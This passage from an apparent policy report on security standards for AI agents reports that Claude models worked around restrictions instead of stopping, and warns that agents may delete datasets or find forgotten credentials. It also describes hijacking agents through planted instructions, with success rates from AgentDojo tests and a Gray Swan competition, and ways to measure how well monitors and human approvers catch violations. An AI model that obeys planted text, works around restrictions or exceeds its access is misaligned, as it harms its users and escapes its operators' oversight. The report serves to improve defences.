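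Evidence therefore has to come from smaller events. The Hugging Face attack was an incident with a real victim. A near miss would be a model that got out of its test environment but was stopped by a second barrier. Failed safeguards, such as a method that gets past a model's refusals or a training run that nobody was monitoring, are more common still.

Raw counts of violations by AI models rise with better monitoring, just as breach reports do. Testers can correct for this by planting violations and measuring what share the monitors catch. Suppose the monitors catch 50 of 100 planted violations in the spring and, after an upgrade, 95 of 100 in the autumn. If they also flag 10 real violations in the spring and 19 in the autumn, the true number was probably about 20 both times, even though the raw count nearly doubled.

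Some AI companies have already set goals that could be checked. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something concerning, and on-call staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. An outside assessor could trigger false alarms and time the response, much as Netflix deliberately causes outages to test its systems. Anthropic wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report them. A yearly count of the serious workarounds that outsiders found first would show whether it had succeeded.

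Incident investigations may become part of the rules as well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, and its draft guidelines include investigating cases in which a model misbehaved. A safety case is a full written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make one as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Those industries have decades of failure records, and AI developers will build up similar records only if they publish their failures in a form that others can compare.

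## Security standards for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by acting through software tools, for example by sending email, running code or making payments, with limited human supervision. Developers' safety frameworks govern the companies that build AI models, while agent standards are also for the organizations that use agents, such as hospitals, banks and shops. Most of the US government's work on agent standards is still at an early stage, so there is time to avoid what happened to the password rules.

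### What agent standards cover

Suppose a manager, Alice, has an agent that reads her email, books her travel and pays small invoices. A standard for this agent has to cover six things, and her employer already has controls for all of them.

| | People and ordinary software | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Each person has an account | Many agents use their user's own login, so records can't tell the two apart |
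| Permissions | Access follows the person's job | Nobody can fully predict what an agent will need |
| Tool access | IT staff install approved programs | An agent may start using new tools in the middle of a task |
| Logging | The log shows who did what | It must also show on whose authority the agent acted |
| Human approval | A manager signs off a few important decisions | An agent may request approval many times a day |
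| Testing | A program normally does the same thing each time | The same instruction can lead to different actions |

The older controls partly depend on people being slow and having some sense of what they shouldn't touch. An employee may have access to thousands of files she will never open, but her agent could go through all of them in an afternoon. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that agents with broad access may use unexpected data and tools, delete whole datasets, or find forgotten credentials that give them more access.

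Agents also bring back an old security problem in a form that is hard to fix. An agent's model usually receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single input, so text in a document can act as a command. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's AI centre, CAISI, explains that an attacker can redirect an agent by planting such text. Checking the agent's identity doesn't help, because a hijacked agent still has valid credentials.

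### What NIST has published

CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative supports standards written by industry, open protocols that let agents and services work together, and research on agent identity and security. Its guidelines are voluntary.

An executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so NIST's newer documents on "SI agents" cover the same systems as its older documents on "AI agents".

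NIST's work on agent identity began with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed applying existing login and permission standards to agents and linking specific users to those agents. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST used these responses in its August post, then published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. It plans to finish with a practice guide based on example systems built in its own laboratories.

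A second project adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to AI. NIST is writing "overlays", each of which selects and adjusts controls for one type of system. In its January outline, NIST (2026) planned five volumes, with the one on agents last, and expected to finish them all in 2027 if it had the resources. The first two drafts were due by the end of June 2026. But NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated in October and lists nothing newer than the January outline. The agent overlay could therefore easily slip past 2027.

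The third piece of work moved much faster. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits.

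Hijacking doesn't count as a control incident under this definition, because the attacker gave the instruction. The distinction is sensible, but a company that finds its agent sending files to a stranger may need days to work out which kind of incident it has. A company that reports only control incidents may also leave out some of the most harmful cases.

The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The report is useful because other developers can now look for the same behaviour in their own systems, which a good score on a security test would not have prompted them to do.

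### How the drafts measure up

These marks use the same scale as those for the older schemes but are even more provisional, because the agent overlay has no text yet and the marks for identity are based on the concept paper and the August post.

| Criterion | Identity project | Control overlays | Incident practices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard for attackers to replace | Partly | Unclear | Partly |
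| A loser measures outcomes | No | No | Partly |
| Changeable part with a trigger | Unclear | Partly | Partly |
| Old rules disappear | No | No | No |
| Independent live checks | No | Unclear | Partly |
| Fixes never cost compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No loosening alone | No | No | No |

The identity project gets a "Partly" for being hard to get around. NIST recommends replacing permanent keys with short-lived ones that work only for a narrow purpose. This makes a stolen key much less useful, but an attacker who hijacks the agent doesn't need to steal the key.

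The overlays have the best structure for keeping up with new threats. NIST matches its catalogue of controls to a separate list of known attacks, so it can revise the list without rewriting the controls. On 9 November it published a new draft of the list, Hamin (2026), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which concentrates on attacks against agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). But the overlay project still refers to the 2025 edition. NIST has said that it will refine earlier drafts as it learns, but that does not commit it to updating the finished overlays whenever the list changes.

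Voluntary guidance also spreads when organizations copy it into their own documents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to get involved early, before the agent standards begin to influence purchasing requirements and their supervisors' decisions. Once a bank has copied a 2027 overlay into its supplier contracts, NIST can't remove it. The "No" marks for old rules are therefore predictions.

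All of this is voluntary, so any organisation can drop the parts it finds inconvenient. Even those that adopt the overlays will apply the controls "on an as-needed basis", according to the January outline. HIPAA similarly lets hospitals decide what is reasonable.

Nobody with money at stake yet has a full count of the losses that agents cause. An insurer covering those losses would have to keep a count, like the insurer behind the Cyber Essentials figures. The incident practices are rated "Partly" because affected parties and the government would at least hear about serious cases. The practices also recommend working with independent outside auditors, but this is voluntary.

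### A fixed list of known attacks

The best evidence on how quickly an agent standard could go out of date comes from hijacking tests that CAISI published in January 2025. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of four simulated workplaces built by researchers at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, the agent gets an ordinary task, and the data it reads along the way contain planted instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions.

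CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models that best resisted known attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks from one of the test's four workplaces. They measured the results on tasks they had held back, so the attacks could not succeed merely by fitting the examples. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces.

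If a standard had required agents to pass the old tests, a buyer would have expected about one attack in nine to work. When the attacker had studied the model, four in five attacks worked against the same agent.

The 81 per cent figure comes from specialists attacking one model that is now two years old, so it doesn't measure the risk of using an agent today. But newer models can still be hijacked. In March 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan released the results of a competition it had designed with the British and American institutes and several developers. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, an average of nearly 600 per participant. Dziemian (2026), writing for the company, reports that they hijacked every model.

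An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. For five harmful tasks, CAISI's attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average after one try and 80 per cent after 25. If every try had had an independent 57 per cent chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so the model must have resisted some of the attacks nearly every time. But even an attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 22 per cent chance of working at least once in 25. An agent that reads a thousand emails a day gives attackers many tries, so a test that tries each attack only once will understate the risk.

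OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications, which the Technology Policy Institute (2026) cites in its review of the comments NIST received on agent security. Such a list is useful for teaching developers what to look for, but it would make a poor pass/fail standard for the same reason as the old hijacking tests.

A better rule would require testers to develop new attacks for the current version of each system. NIST suggests competitions as one way to do this, but they are expensive, and the Technology Policy Institute points out that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms. It would make more sense for the model's developer to pay for this testing and publish the results, and for a small firm to test only what it controls, such as whether its agent can reach the payroll. Stevie Bergman of CAISI told an industry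 conference that organisations adopting agents need help evaluating them, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*.

### One user and one model version

Another assumption that could easily end up in checklists is that every agent has an identifiable person behind it. Linking Alice's agent to Alice works well inside her company, where the IT department runs both accounts. It gets harder when her agent passes a booking to a travel company's agent, which passes it to a hotel's. The hotel may see only the travel company's credentials. Engineers are working on credentials that would carry the original permission along such a chain and narrow it at each step.

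Telling a user from their agent is even harder when the user is a member of the public. An online shop that sees a login from Alice's personal account may have no way to tell whether she or her agent is buying the shoes. NIST's concept paper leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources for now, which is reasonable for a first project. But if customers copy the resulting guide into rules for consumer services, they will be applying it to a case that NIST set aside.

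Even a perfect record of who authorised what may not be enough. A reader commented on NIST's August post that an agent can drift from what the person originally wanted while every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. Permissions limit what an agent can reach, but detecting the drift requires monitoring the whole task.

The other assumption is that the model stays the same. CAISI found that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older attacks much better than the previous version, though both had the same name. Changing supplier can matter more. NIST found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones. A firm that switched its agent from a leading American model to a DeepSeek model could lose a good deal of protection even if its identity checks, permissions and logs did not change.

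FIPS 140 certifies one fixed version of a product, which discourages vendors from fixing flaws. This problem would be worse for agents, since a developer may update a model several times during a one-year certificate. A standard for agents could instead let firms install each update at once and require them to repeat the security tests within, say, two weeks.

### Rewriting "a person must approve each action"

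Requiring a person to approve each of an agent's actions is the most intuitive rule and also the one most likely to go out of date. It seems cautious, and it is easy to audit because the log shows a click for every action.

NIST warned in an August post that relying too heavily on human approval leads to "consent fatigue". Attackers already exploit this with login prompts, sending so many to a victim's phone that the victim eventually accepts one. An agent that constantly asks for permission trains its user to click "allow" in the same way. Approval also requires the user to see what the agent is really doing. In the Gray Swan competition, attackers were able to hijack agents without the user noticing on every model tested.

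The rule can be rewritten so that the part likely to change is separate from the part that isn't:

| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Lasting duty | Before an agent does anything that could cause serious or irreversible harm, a check that the agent can't influence must be able to stop it. |
| Changeable list | The types of action that need a check, and the kind of check for each. |
| Revision triggers | Every six months; after any control incident, hijacking or near miss that the checks failed to stop; and whenever approvers catch fewer than 80 per cent of planted requests. |

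The first list might let Alice's agent read her calendar without asking, since the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) already describes repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks as suitable for agents. Software could block any file sent to an address outside an approved list. Paying a new supplier would need Alice's approval, and deleting a database would need approval from two people. Before approving the payment, Alice should see the payee and amount directly from the bank's system, because a hijacker could have changed the agent's summary. European rules for online card payments already tie each approval to the amount and payee.

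Requiring approval only for listed actions is safer if the list covers enough of the harmful ones. As an invented example, suppose that hurried staff who have to approve everything stop 20 of every 100 harmful actions. Under the new rule they see far fewer requests and stop 80 per cent of the harmful ones they see. If the list covers 90 of the 100, they stop 72, but if it covers only 20, they stop 16. On these figures, the new rule is safer only if the list covers more than a quarter of the harmful actions. Firms would have to measure the real figures by planting harmful requests, which they should do anyway because one of the revision triggers depends on the results.

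AI companies are also trying to cut the number of approval requests by having the user approve a "flight plan" for the whole task. That would fit the rewritten rule if software outside the agent blocks any step that isn't in the plan. An auditor would have to fail it under the old wording, because nobody approved each action.

NIST or a similar body could publish a minimum list of actions that need approval and the conditions for adding to it, as CISA does for exploited flaws. Firms could add entries but not remove them, since a busy manager might otherwise remove whatever was slowing the agents down. Payment thresholds are harder to standardise, because £500 is trivial for a bank and serious for a café. Firms would probably have to set the amounts themselves, and an auditor would then need to check that they weren't so high that nothing ever needed approval.
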